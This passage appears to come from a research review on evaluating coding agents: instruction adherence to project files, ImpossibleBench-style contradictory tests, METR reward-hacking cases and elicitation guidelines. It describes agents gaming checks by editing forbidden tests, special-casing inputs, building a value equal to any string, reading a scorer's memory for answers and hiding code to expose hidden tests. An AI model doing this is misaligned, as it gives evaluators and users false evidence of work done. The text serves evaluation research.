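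The judge is so unstable that the absolute scores are doubtful and close comparisons between models are useless. A model's score on a single task varied by an average of 15.6 points over its three attempts, more than the 13.7-point gap between the best and worst models. Huang and colleagues accept this. When they compared only the verdicts available for every model, the uncertainty intervals were too wide to separate any two neighbours in the ranking.

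The gap between the two kinds of rule is more reliable. GPT-5.2, the judge, could have created it only by being stricter about opposing rules for all 12 models. The 5,013 verdicts that came from software alone also show a gap for every model, averaging 13.1 points. Most of the difference between this figure and the overall 5.8 arises because opposing rules make up only 19% of the software verdicts, so they lower the ordinary accuracy, which includes them, by less. Comparing the opposing rules directly with the rest gives a gap of about 16 points for the software verdicts and 12 for the whole benchmark.

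The labels are a weaker point. Only 44.1% of the verdicts on opposing rules rest on labels from the reruns with the rule withheld. Another 46.5% rest on earlier annotations, and the researchers could not trace the origin of the remaining 9.4%. When they used only labels from the reruns, the mean gap grew to 11.8 points, or 10.2 if seven of the nine models had to agree. The annotated labels therefore do not seem to have produced the effect, and may have diluted it by including rules that many models follow without being told.

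### Thirty-three checks at once

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure whether coding agents follow the rules around a task separately from whether they solve it. The benchmark has 217 tasks in 34 environments and uses three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source Kilo, and Factory.ai's Droid. Each task has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 33 on average, covering everything the agent was told. To write the checklists, the researchers ran a reference agent 16 times per task and had GPT-5.1 propose checks from the records. People then reviewed the results. Three judge models score each run. Their verdicts matched those of human experts 81.5% of the time (kappa 0.63), while two experts matched each other 91.0% of the time.

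The eight models passed between 79.8% and 85.6% of individual checks, but they passed every check in only 9.7% to 28.1% of runs. Ding and colleagues call this a gap between following single instructions and succeeding end to end. However, a large drop was inevitable. If 33 checks each had an independent 85.6% chance of passing, an agent would pass them all in less than 1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 28.1% of runs, so its failures must be clustered, with many runs having none and some having a lot.

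The headline scores combine rule-following with task completion, so they don't show a gap between the two. Of the 7,098 checks, 79.2% concern formats, styles and policies, and 12.5% concern whether the agent wrote the required code. The results don't include a separate pass rate from running tests on the finished code, and the closest substitute is a breakdown by the source of the instruction. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 passed every check on the user's request in 71.1% of cases and every check on the system prompt in 44.0%. It seems to have followed the user's request more reliably than the system prompt, although the number of checks also differs between the sources.

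In Claude Code, the models passed 89.6% to 97.9% of the checks on CLAUDE.md, compared with 78.0% to 86.3% for the system prompt. Annotators wrote many of the system prompts around rules that agents were known to violate, and paired those prompts with requests that tempt the agent to break the rules. The project files were not designed this way, so they may contain more rules that agents follow by default. The benchmark has no runs that withhold the rules, so its results can't show whether agents followed a rule because it was in the file or would have done so anyway.

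The next table shows how four of the models fared in each harness. "All" is the percentage of runs that passed every check, and "each" is the percentage of individual checks passed.

| Model | Claude Code: all | Claude Code: each | Kilo: all | Kilo: each | Droid: all | Droid: each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.4 | 84.4 | 20.0 | 89.3 | 40.2 | 94.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 18.6 | 82.8 | 16.5 | 87.0 | 15.4 | 92.4 |
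| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8 | 80.9 | 15.2 | 84.6 | 12.0 | 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 | 80.9 | 4.4 | 80.9 | 7.8 | 84.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every check almost four times as often in Claude Code as in Kilo, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate hardly changed. These results can't all be attributed to the harness, because the checks also differed. Only the Claude Code runs include checks on skill files, for instance, and the Droid runs also have none on memory files. This is therefore not a paired comparison, unlike those researchers have made of pass rates in different harnesses.

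Another experiment, by Ding and colleagues, comes close to a capability control. They took Claude Code runs in which agents had failed some checks, gave four models explicit feedback on the failures, and had them try again. The share of runs that passed every check rose by 7.2 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and 16.8 for ChatGLM-4.6, so the agents could evidently follow some of the rules they had broken. But the experiment had no group that tried again without feedback, and a second attempt at a task chosen for its failures will often go better by luck.

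### One comment in every function

Programmers often advise each other to keep project files short, put important rules at the end, and avoid contradictions. Comparing real projects is a poor way to test this advice, because long files tend to belong to large projects with several authors and more than one set of rules. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) varied these features independently in 1,650 Claude Code sessions.

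Every file contained the same rule, which was to begin each new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. This rule helps separate instruction handling from skill because any model that can write a function can write the comment. The comment appeared in none of the 1,669 functions from sessions without a project file, so all compliance is a response to the instruction and there is no need to estimate a default rate.

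Testing every combination of features would have required 120 conditions, so McMillan started from a reference file of 250 lines, with the rule at the top, and changed either one feature or a selected pair at a time. Contradiction was the exception because it needs a second file to carry the opposing rule. Each condition had 50 sessions, ten on each of five coding tasks. The main results are for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the feature had no effect.

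| Feature | Levels | Functions with the comment (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in lines | 25, 100, 250, 500 | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 | 0.16 |
| Position of the rule | top, quarter, middle, three-quarters, bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 | 0.83 |
| Number of files | one, two, four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 | 0.19 |
| Contradicting rule | absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 | 0.76 |

None of the features, nor the three pairs of features that McMillan tested, made a detectable difference. A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To tell these apart, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data favoured no effect over an effect by about ten to one for length and nineteen to one for contradiction. The length figure comes from a test for a steady trend, so it is weaker evidence on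 whether very short files do slightly worse, as the 60.0% might suggest. There was no such support for position or number of files, where effects of up to about six points remain possible. The results also don't cover files of thousands of lines.

The most surprising null result is that compliance stayed the same when a second file contradicted the first by telling the agent to put no comments inside function bodies other than documentation. Other experiments put the conflicting rules in different kinds of places, and their results for project files differ. In a side experiment by Huang and colleagues, with four conflicts over style, models followed project files about as often as system prompts and user requests, and followed all three more often than tool and skill descriptions. In 32 conflicts that Ding and colleagues constructed, models followed the system prompt over the project file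 in 61% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, and the user's request over the project file in 67% to 96%. With so few conflicts, the choice of subject could easily account for the difference. For example, six of the eight models always obeyed a system prompt that banned a destructive command the user then requested, but two of those six never kept to a system prompt's 300-word limit when the user wanted detail.

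In McMillan's data, the rate did vary with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 82.6% and 84.4% of functions in two small tasks that usually needed a single function. In the three larger tasks, the rate was 72.7% for a login system, 71.3% for an analytics page and 45.1% for refactoring an existing sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly involved changing existing code, which may explain its low rate, but one task is not enough to establish this.

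Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, so if one function had a 70% chance of carrying the comment, the next had a chance of about 69%. The decline was steep for the analytics page and absent on average for the login system. The first omission typically came as early as the fourth function. McMillan noticed the pattern only after collecting the data and recommends replication. Ding and colleagues found a similar decline over longer runs for most models, but harder tasks may also have made those runs longer. In McMillan's sessions the rule didn't change or become harder, so loss of skill is an unlikely explanation.

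Under the reference conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 added the comment to 54.9% of functions, while Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, added it to 67.7%. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0% when it wrote code, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with extended reasoning switched on, so the improvement may not come from the model itself. In 38 of 150 sessions, Opus 4.7 wrote no code and instead asked a clarifying question, to which McMillan's harness allowed no reply. McMillan reported these sessions separately, which avoided treating a reasonable question as a failure to follow the rule.

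### Do project files help agents finish tasks?

People write project files partly because they hope agents will solve more problems with them. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this with four agents on two sets of Python tasks. The first was a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, whose projects have no such files, so each agent generated its own. The second was a new set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written project files. On that set, the agents worked without a file, with a generated one, or with the one the developers wrote.

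Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and by 2 points on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes is statistically significant (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21). The developers' files outperformed the generated ones (p = 0.038), but that is one of four comparisons and would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The effect on cost is much clearer, as generated files made the runs 20% to 23% more expensive and the developers' files added up to 19%.

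The latest version of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* concludes that the files do not generally improve task success, and its p-values support no stronger claim. One ICLR 2026 conference abstract of the paper reports that the files "tend to reduce task success rates", and McMillan repeats that stronger conclusion. Another abstract by Gloaguen and colleagues reports no improvement.

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that poor instruction following cannot explain the lack of improvement. The agents ran more tests and searched more of the code when a file was present. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. That difference may not be entirely due to the file, because a file that mentions uv probably belongs to a project that uses it, and some agents would have found that out for themselves. But agents also used project-specific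 tools more often when the researchers added a file to the same tasks, and that comparison does not have this problem.

Agents follow project files but don't solve more tasks with them, perhaps partly because the files contain little that an agent needs and cannot find on its own. Many files include an overview of the code, but agents given an overview did not reach the relevant files any sooner. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) looked for the cause in failed runs. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex attempted 17, three times under each of three conditions: with no project file, with the file in every prompt, and with reference pages to consult when needed. Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs under these conditions, respectively, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%.

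Khatri then examined runs that had failed only a few tests. In one, the agent had built an entire code optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it made the program retry after a login token expired, although the task called for renewing the token in advance. These were programming and design mistakes, and nothing in the project's file would have prevented them. The agents had attempted the task as intended but lacked the skill to complete it, so better instructions would have helped little.

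The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size missed a 30-point effect 43% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most tasks were also uninformative because an agent either always passed or always failed them. Six of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for only one of the two agents, so tasks chosen to suit one agent may not reveal an effect on another.

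A project file can also help in ways that a pass rate doesn't measure. One of Khatri's projects warns in its file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per session instead of 3.7, and its sessions were 23% shorter. The saving is tentative because there were only five tasks, but the warning was meant to save time, and there was no reason to expect it to change how many tasks the agent solved.

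## Tasks whose tests contradict the instructions

To build *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from existing benchmarks and changed only the tests, so that they contradict the written specification. A coding agent that follows the specification fails these tests, and it can pass only by violating the specification. Zhong and colleagues therefore call the pass rate on these tasks the cheating rate.

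### One wrong answer, or two answers at once

A one-off alteration changes the expected output of a single test. If f(2) should be 4, the altered test requires 5. A conflicting alteration keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected output, so f(2) has to be both 4 and 5. A program can pass a test with a one-off alteration by treating that input as an exception. Unless the agent interferes with the tests, a program can pass conflicting tests only by returning different outputs for the same input, for instance by counting its own calls.

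Claude Sonnet 4 made both alterations to 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues kept an alteration only if the reference fix and the unmodified code both failed the new tests. A test file that doesn't run also meets that condition. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that used the same benchmark, reports broken test files in 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones. Repairing a file so that it runs is different from faking an answer, so the original SWE-bench rates are less reliable as a measure of faking than they appear from the study's design.

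The SWE-bench agents could open and edit the tests, although the prompt forbade editing them. They could submit up to ten times and got feedback after each failure. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for OpenAI's o3. On the conflicting versions, the pass rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Rates were far lower on the LiveCodeBench problems, where the models had no tools and could only submit code. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions of those problems.

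On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly passed by writing a special case for the altered test, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly passed by editing the test file. In one conflicting task, GPT-5 passed by creating a value that counted as equal to any string.

An agent can edit a test and still follow the specification. One altered test required two references to the same class to be different objects. Sonnet 3.7 changed it to require the same object, which is the correct behaviour. The model broke the ban on editing tests, but its code may have done exactly what the specification asked. A pass therefore shows that an agent broke some instruction, but an evaluator has to read the code to find out which.

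### What the unaltered tasks add

The original tasks serve as a control for capability. When the models could see the tests and were allowed several submissions, they passed an average of 83% of the original SWE-bench tasks. A model that solves an original task could have written the specified code for the altered version and reported the contradiction. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on the altered versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. If models cheated because they lacked the skill, one would expect the opposite.

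An attempt that follows the instructions on an altered task never passes, so c is zero in the first section's identity, score = fc + (1 − f)g, and the cheating rate is (1 − f)g. Since g cannot exceed 1, GPT-5's rate of 76% means that it followed all its instructions in at most 24% of runs. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the model may have followed its instructions or may have tried to cheat and failed.

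*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reran the LiveCodeBench tasks with newer models, again using the unaltered tasks as a control. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 57 of 60 unaltered tasks but only 1.7% of the altered ones. Adding an exception for one input is easier than solving the problem, so the low rate is unlikely to be due to a lack of skill. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29 of 30 unaltered tasks and 21.7% of the altered ones. All of its passes on altered tasks were on one-off tasks, where it passed 39 of 90. No model passed a conflicting task, but this is weaker evidence of restraint because a single exception isn't enough to pass those tasks.

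The 83% score on the original tasks also includes some passes that give little evidence of programming skill. Zhong and colleagues ran an automated monitor over successful runs on those tasks and read some of the runs it flagged. In most of the runs they read, the agent had in fact cheated by editing tests or writing special cases, although an honest solution existed.

### How much the wording matters

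Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. The loosest told the model to implement the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible on these tasks. The strictest told it to stop if a test was inconsistent with the specification, explain the flaw and not tailor the code to pass it. GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The prompts made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original problems, so a benchmark with sound tests would not have revealed the effect.

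The wording mattered less on SWE-bench. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate on conflicting tasks from 54% to 66%, and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. The harness had a larger effect. The strict prompt told agents to stop at a flawed test, but the harness kept returning failed submissions and gave the agents no way to end the run. When the researchers let agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less.

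Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing but also lowered honest scores. Making the tests read-only restored the honest scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, though agents could still write code that handled the test cases specially.

### Did the models take the tests for the specification?

Tests often settle details that a description leaves open, as in the paired-rule experiment described earlier, and a sensible programmer follows the tests. Some models may have likewise treated the altered tests as a correction to the specification.

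Ozer and Nti (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small Python tasks with five tests each, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told agents in the prompt to follow the specification and not edit the tests, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its 120 episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never did.

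In an exploratory follow-up, Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority over any test that contradicted it. No cheating occurred in any of the 280 episodes, including 200 from models that had previously cheated at least 65% of the time. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek had recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases, but they may not have known whether to follow the specification or the tests, and the original prompt gave them a reason to choose the tests.

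Confusion about whether the test or the specification takes priority does not explain all the cheating. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks. Adding the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" reduced that to one, possibly because the instruction was clearer. Adding "This session is recorded" reduced it to six, although that sentence gives no information about which takes priority. The notice may have made the model expect detection or reminded it of a norm, and Ghosh cannot separate these explanations.

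Passes on the conflicting tasks are also hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because no ordinary function satisfies their tests. An agent might sincerely think it was repairing a faulty test file, but that does not explain why it would create a value that equals every string. The looser prompts probably measure how a model resolves unclear instructions, while passes under the strictest prompt are better evidence that it disregards instructions. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on none of Ozer and Nti's tasks but on 43% of Ghosh's one-off tasks, so neither rate describes the model in general.

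### Telling models not to cheat

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, found similar behaviour in tests it had not altered. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. The scoring code would time the program and compare its output with a known correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the scorer's memory for that answer and returned it. It also disabled a step the timer relied on, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

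METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have made the scoring easier to exploit, but those tasks were also harder and used different harnesses.

For one RE-Bench task, METR measured how often o3's first response contained a plan to exploit the scoring. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results:

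| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to exploit the scoring (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95 |
| Do not cheat | 80 |
| Do not reward hack | 70 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70 |

With 20 runs per prompt, the drop from 80% to 70% is two runs, and none of these differences is distinguishable from chance. o3 responded strongly to the strict prompt in ImpossibleBench. That prompt described the flaw o3 might find and what to do about it, whereas "do not cheat" doesn't specify what counts as cheating. The tasks also differed, so the wording may not explain the stronger response.

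METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to take the scorer's answer matched the user's intention, and o3 replied "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits matched the user's intention. In newer experiments by AISI, models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often called it allowed behaviour, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Self-reports therefore can't establish intent for models in general.

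Newer models do not consistently cheat more or less than older ones. Rogero surveyed measurements from 2025 and 2026 and found mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. In a test that OpenAI built around difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did.

### Counting an exploited pass

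An evaluator who finds passes that relied on an exploit has to decide how to score them. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 pass legitimately, 30 pass through an exploit and 30 fail. Counting the exploits as failures gives a pass rate of 40%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. Discarding them leaves 40 passes in 70 attempts, or 57%.

Each rule makes an assumption about what the model would have done without the exploit. Counting the exploits as failures assumes that it would have solved none of those 30 tasks, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Discarding them assumes that it would have solved them at the same rate as the rest, which overestimates its ability if models mostly exploit the hard tasks. Exploits also show that the model can find weaknesses in software, which a risk assessor may want to record separately.

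Whether cheating counts as failure or success matters most when few tasks determine the estimate. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

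According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. An estimate of 270 hours therefore extrapolates far beyond any task in the set. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the resulting estimate of 71 hours has a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

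Closing the loophole and rerunning the test is better than any counting rule. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding-tool company Cursor, reports such a rerun on SWE-bench Pro. In the original runs, an auditing model classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes as having retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web. With web access restricted and the project's later history removed, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Counting the retrieved fixes as failures would have given about 32% (0.37 × 87.1), so Opus could evidently pass most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Part of the drop may be due to losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

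Evaluators may not even agree on which runs involved cheating. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and gave some models internet access while telling them that cheating was prohibited. For the three stronger models, a majority of nine model judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, but the judges disagreed with each other on 40% to 57% of tasks. *ImpossibleBench* largely avoids this problem because cheating can be identified from its altered tests without a judge.

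### Fixes the model remembers

A model without web access can still use fixes it memorised in training. It can then pass the unaltered task, which serves as the capability control, without being able to solve it unaided. If it cheats on the altered version, an evaluator may wrongly conclude that it could have written the specified code itself. This risk applies to ImpossibleBench because 349 of its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified.

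OpenAI looked for memorised fixes in that benchmark by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short piece of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and the programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

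These examples show that the models have memorized the fixes, but a model that recites a fix when coaxed may not use it in an ordinary run. Tasks that a model should not be able to pass honestly give better evidence that models use memorized fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The results do not show how much of a model's total score comes from memory.

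SWE-bench Pro contains accidental contradictions that could serve the same purpose. In one task that OpenAI examined, the description shows lines of text beginning with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the description fails. A single pass could be a slip or a lucky guess, but passes on many such tasks would suggest that the model had seen the tests or the fix.

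A capability control can prevent a model from passing by memory if the evaluator changes the requirement and the tests together. The fix that GPT-5.2 recited makes a login function return early if the username or password is missing. An evaluator could instead specify that the function should raise an error in that case, and write tests to match. The old fix would fail those tests, so a model would have to program the change to pass.

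## How METR separated fixable failures from real limits

In March 2024, METR published an experiment and a set of guidelines about test scores that are too low because nobody fixed failures that were easy to fix. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities has to leave a safety margin, because its own staff, or someone who steals the model, may later get it to perform better than it did in testing. METR wanted to estimate roughly how large that margin should be.

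### How much post-training added to GPT-4

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families for the experiment. Coding and computer tasks, such as repairing a server or building a small web service from a specification, made up 36% of the total weight, and question answering and reasoning made up 61%. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens on a task. Scores had levelled off by that point, so a higher limit would probably not have helped.

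The researchers began with a simple harness that let the model run Bash and Python commands, and tried three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in it: the base model, the first public release and the June 2023 update. They then kept the June model and improved the harness in stages, first adopting OpenAI's format for calling tools, then adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the last stage, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked the best one.

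| Model | Harness | Tasks solved (%, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | Simple | 5 ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Simple | 30 ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | All of METR's improvements | 38 ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training raised the score by about 26 percentage points, roughly as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own improvements added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that gain runs from just below zero to about 16 points. A paired analysis might narrow the interval, because both agents did the same tasks, but the published figures are consistent with either no improvement or a substantial one.

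METR tentatively concluded that raising a model's abilities dramatically is hard after competent training as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. Making an agent worse is apparently much easier. Two open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

METR left out GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, because OpenAI had probably built it on a different base model. If it had scored higher, METR couldn't have told whether the post-training or the initial training was responsible. The comparison with the base model was also imperfect, because that model needed a different prompt, with a worked example of an agent's behaviour, and METR spent only a day or two improving the prompt. More work might have raised the base model's 5% score and reduced the apparent effect of post-training.

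The choice of tasks may also have inflated the differences. METR picked tasks whose difficulty it expected to be informative, and it included some families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of their tasks. Other features of the experiment could have made the estimates too low. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. The tasks were also not particularly dangerous. OpenAI may have done less to optimise its models for dangerous tasks, which would leave more easy gains on them.

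The 26-point gain also doesn't show whether post-training made GPT-4 attempt more of the tasks as intended or taught it to do them better. METR did not need to separate the two to set a safety margin, because either kind of gain adds to what a thief could do with the base model.

### Three classes of failure

METR's guidelines describe how to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work. The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it a command line, room to reason and some way to manage long tasks. If there are several versions of the model or harness, the evaluator uses the highest-scoring one.

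Next, the evaluator runs the agent on a development set, which is reserved for finding and fixing problems. They read the failed runs, deal with the most important causes and run the agent again. They can stop when they have fixed the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type. If new types of failure keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five biggest causes. They run the agent on the test set only after this process ends, and they have not used its tasks for tuning.

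What happens to a failure depends on its class:

| Class | Coding example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the end of the task description | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands how two processes share data | Try to improve the model or harness | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix that also suits other tasks | Leave it, unless the evaluator decided to treat this type as spurious |

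A spurious failure is one that a small change in training or the harness fixes, and the same fix works on nearly all other tasks. Such a failure can greatly change a score without reflecting the model's underlying ability. METR counts refusals as spurious because a little fine-tuning will usually remove them. A tradeoff is a failure that is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may hurt performance on others. For instance, an evaluator could tell an overcareful agent to work faster, but the agent might then submit broken code on tasks that need checking.

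Requiring a fix to work across tasks helps determine how much assistance an evaluator may give. METR allows facts that could go into every prompt, such as the date or an explanation of the tools. If an agent fails because it lacks a hint about a specific bug, METR counts the failure as a real limit.

According to METR, a spurious habit recurs in the same direction, and an attentive person with no specialist knowledge can spot it. For example, an agent might always stop halfway and suggest that someone else finish the program, a habit that one sentence in the prompt might correct. METR classes it as a real limit when an agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will take, because the agent is bad at estimating.

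The separate test set guards against overfitting, in which the evaluator tunes the harness to peculiarities of the development tasks. Suppose an agent solves 70% of the development tasks but only 45% of similarly difficult test tasks. METR treats such a gap as a warning sign, especially if the agent also fails in different ways on the two sets. It recommends also testing a less tuned agent to see whether the tuning has lowered the test score.

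Failures on easy tasks are another warning sign, because they suggest that something other than difficulty is stopping the agent. Successes on very hard tasks may mean that the agent can pass with a lucky guess. Scores that vary widely on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may indicate an ambiguous description or a harness that sometimes crashes.

METR's rules deliberately make it easier to raise a score than to lower it. Evaluators can repair spurious failures, but they must meet a stricter standard to dismiss successes, and METR treats a significant fall in the score after they exclude or repeat runs as evidence of gaming. This makes sense if the evaluator is a developer who would like its model to look harmless. It also means that the final score differs from an ordinary test result, because evaluators look for faults mainly in the runs that failed.

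METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the three classes behave as described. In its overview of the guidelines, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. It warned that misclassified failures could make the estimate too high or too low, and that some fixable weaknesses might never show up as a specific failure to fix.

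### Most of o1's failures looked fixable

In late 2024, METR had difficulty applying this approach to OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering. METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did not outperform the best public model it had already tested, but it would not state an upper bound on their abilities. The models seemed to reason and plan well, and a small amount of work on the harness had raised their scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, but METR's access had ended, apparently after about ten days.

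METR later evaluated an early version of the full o1 model, and about 70% of the failures it observed looked spurious. A METR researcher cautioned that the organisation used the term broadly and did not expect small changes to the harness to fix all of these failures. The researcher estimated that, in experiments with earlier models, about half of the problems METR had classed as spurious could be fixed with a little effort.

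Some made-up numbers show how much uncertainty this leaves. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs, and 42 of the 60 failures (70%) look spurious. Counting all 42 as successes, as the guidelines allow, gives a score of 82%. If only half of them are fixable and every repaired run succeeds, the score is 61%.

Even 61% may be too high, because a repaired run can still fail for a real reason. Among the runs without a spurious failure, the agent passed 40 and failed 18, a success rate of 69%. If the 21 repaired runs succeed at the same rate, they add about 14 successes and bring the score to 54%. An evaluator who has repaired nothing has only the original 40% and can only guess, within a wide range, how much higher the score would be after repairs.

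METR's caution about o1-preview proved reasonable. The same researcher reported that the model's coding improved substantially after release as people ran it in better harnesses, and expected similar gains for o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, tested o1 separately and also described their results as preliminary and partial.

METR's early results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, were also preliminary. METR's Beth Barnes presented them that month in a talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*. They covered a set of AI research tasks that human experts had also attempted. The tasks often included an unusual restriction so that a model could not do well by repeating a memorised solution. One task, for example, was to build a language model without using division or exponentiation. Comparisons between models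 on such tasks could also depend on the number and length of attempts. If one model gained more than another from taking the best of several short attempts, a test that gave each a single long attempt would hide part of its advantage.

### Judging a fix without making it

Some faults are easy to classify. If the harness cut off the last paragraph of a task, anyone can see that in the log, restore the paragraph and rerun the task. A model's habits are harder to classify, because calling them "easily fixable" means predicting the result of work that nobody has done. The guidelines rely on these predictions to save labour, and if the researcher's estimate is right, about half of them were wrong for earlier models.

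METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly available parameters, sometimes repeated a failed action many times, invented output for commands that had returned nothing, and misread its scores because of simple arithmetic mistakes. The repetition looks like a spurious failure. The arithmetic mistakes could be a real weakness, or a tradeoff if the model should have used Python instead.

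METR suspected that DeepSeek had done little to train the model as an agent, and thought that basic agent training could improve it significantly. Elsewhere in the report, METR guessed that much more elicitation, including such training, would not significantly change its results. The two guesses are compatible if "results" means the conclusion that DeepSeek-V3 was no more dangerous than existing models. Neither guess includes an estimate of how much the score would have risen.

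METR's basic harness worked well for most frontier models but not for DeepSeek-V3. Switching that model to a harness called Triframe, which has the model propose six commands at each step and runs the one it rates highest, improved its performance significantly. An evaluator who used only the basic harness could easily have mistaken some of DeepSeek-V3's failures for limits of the model.

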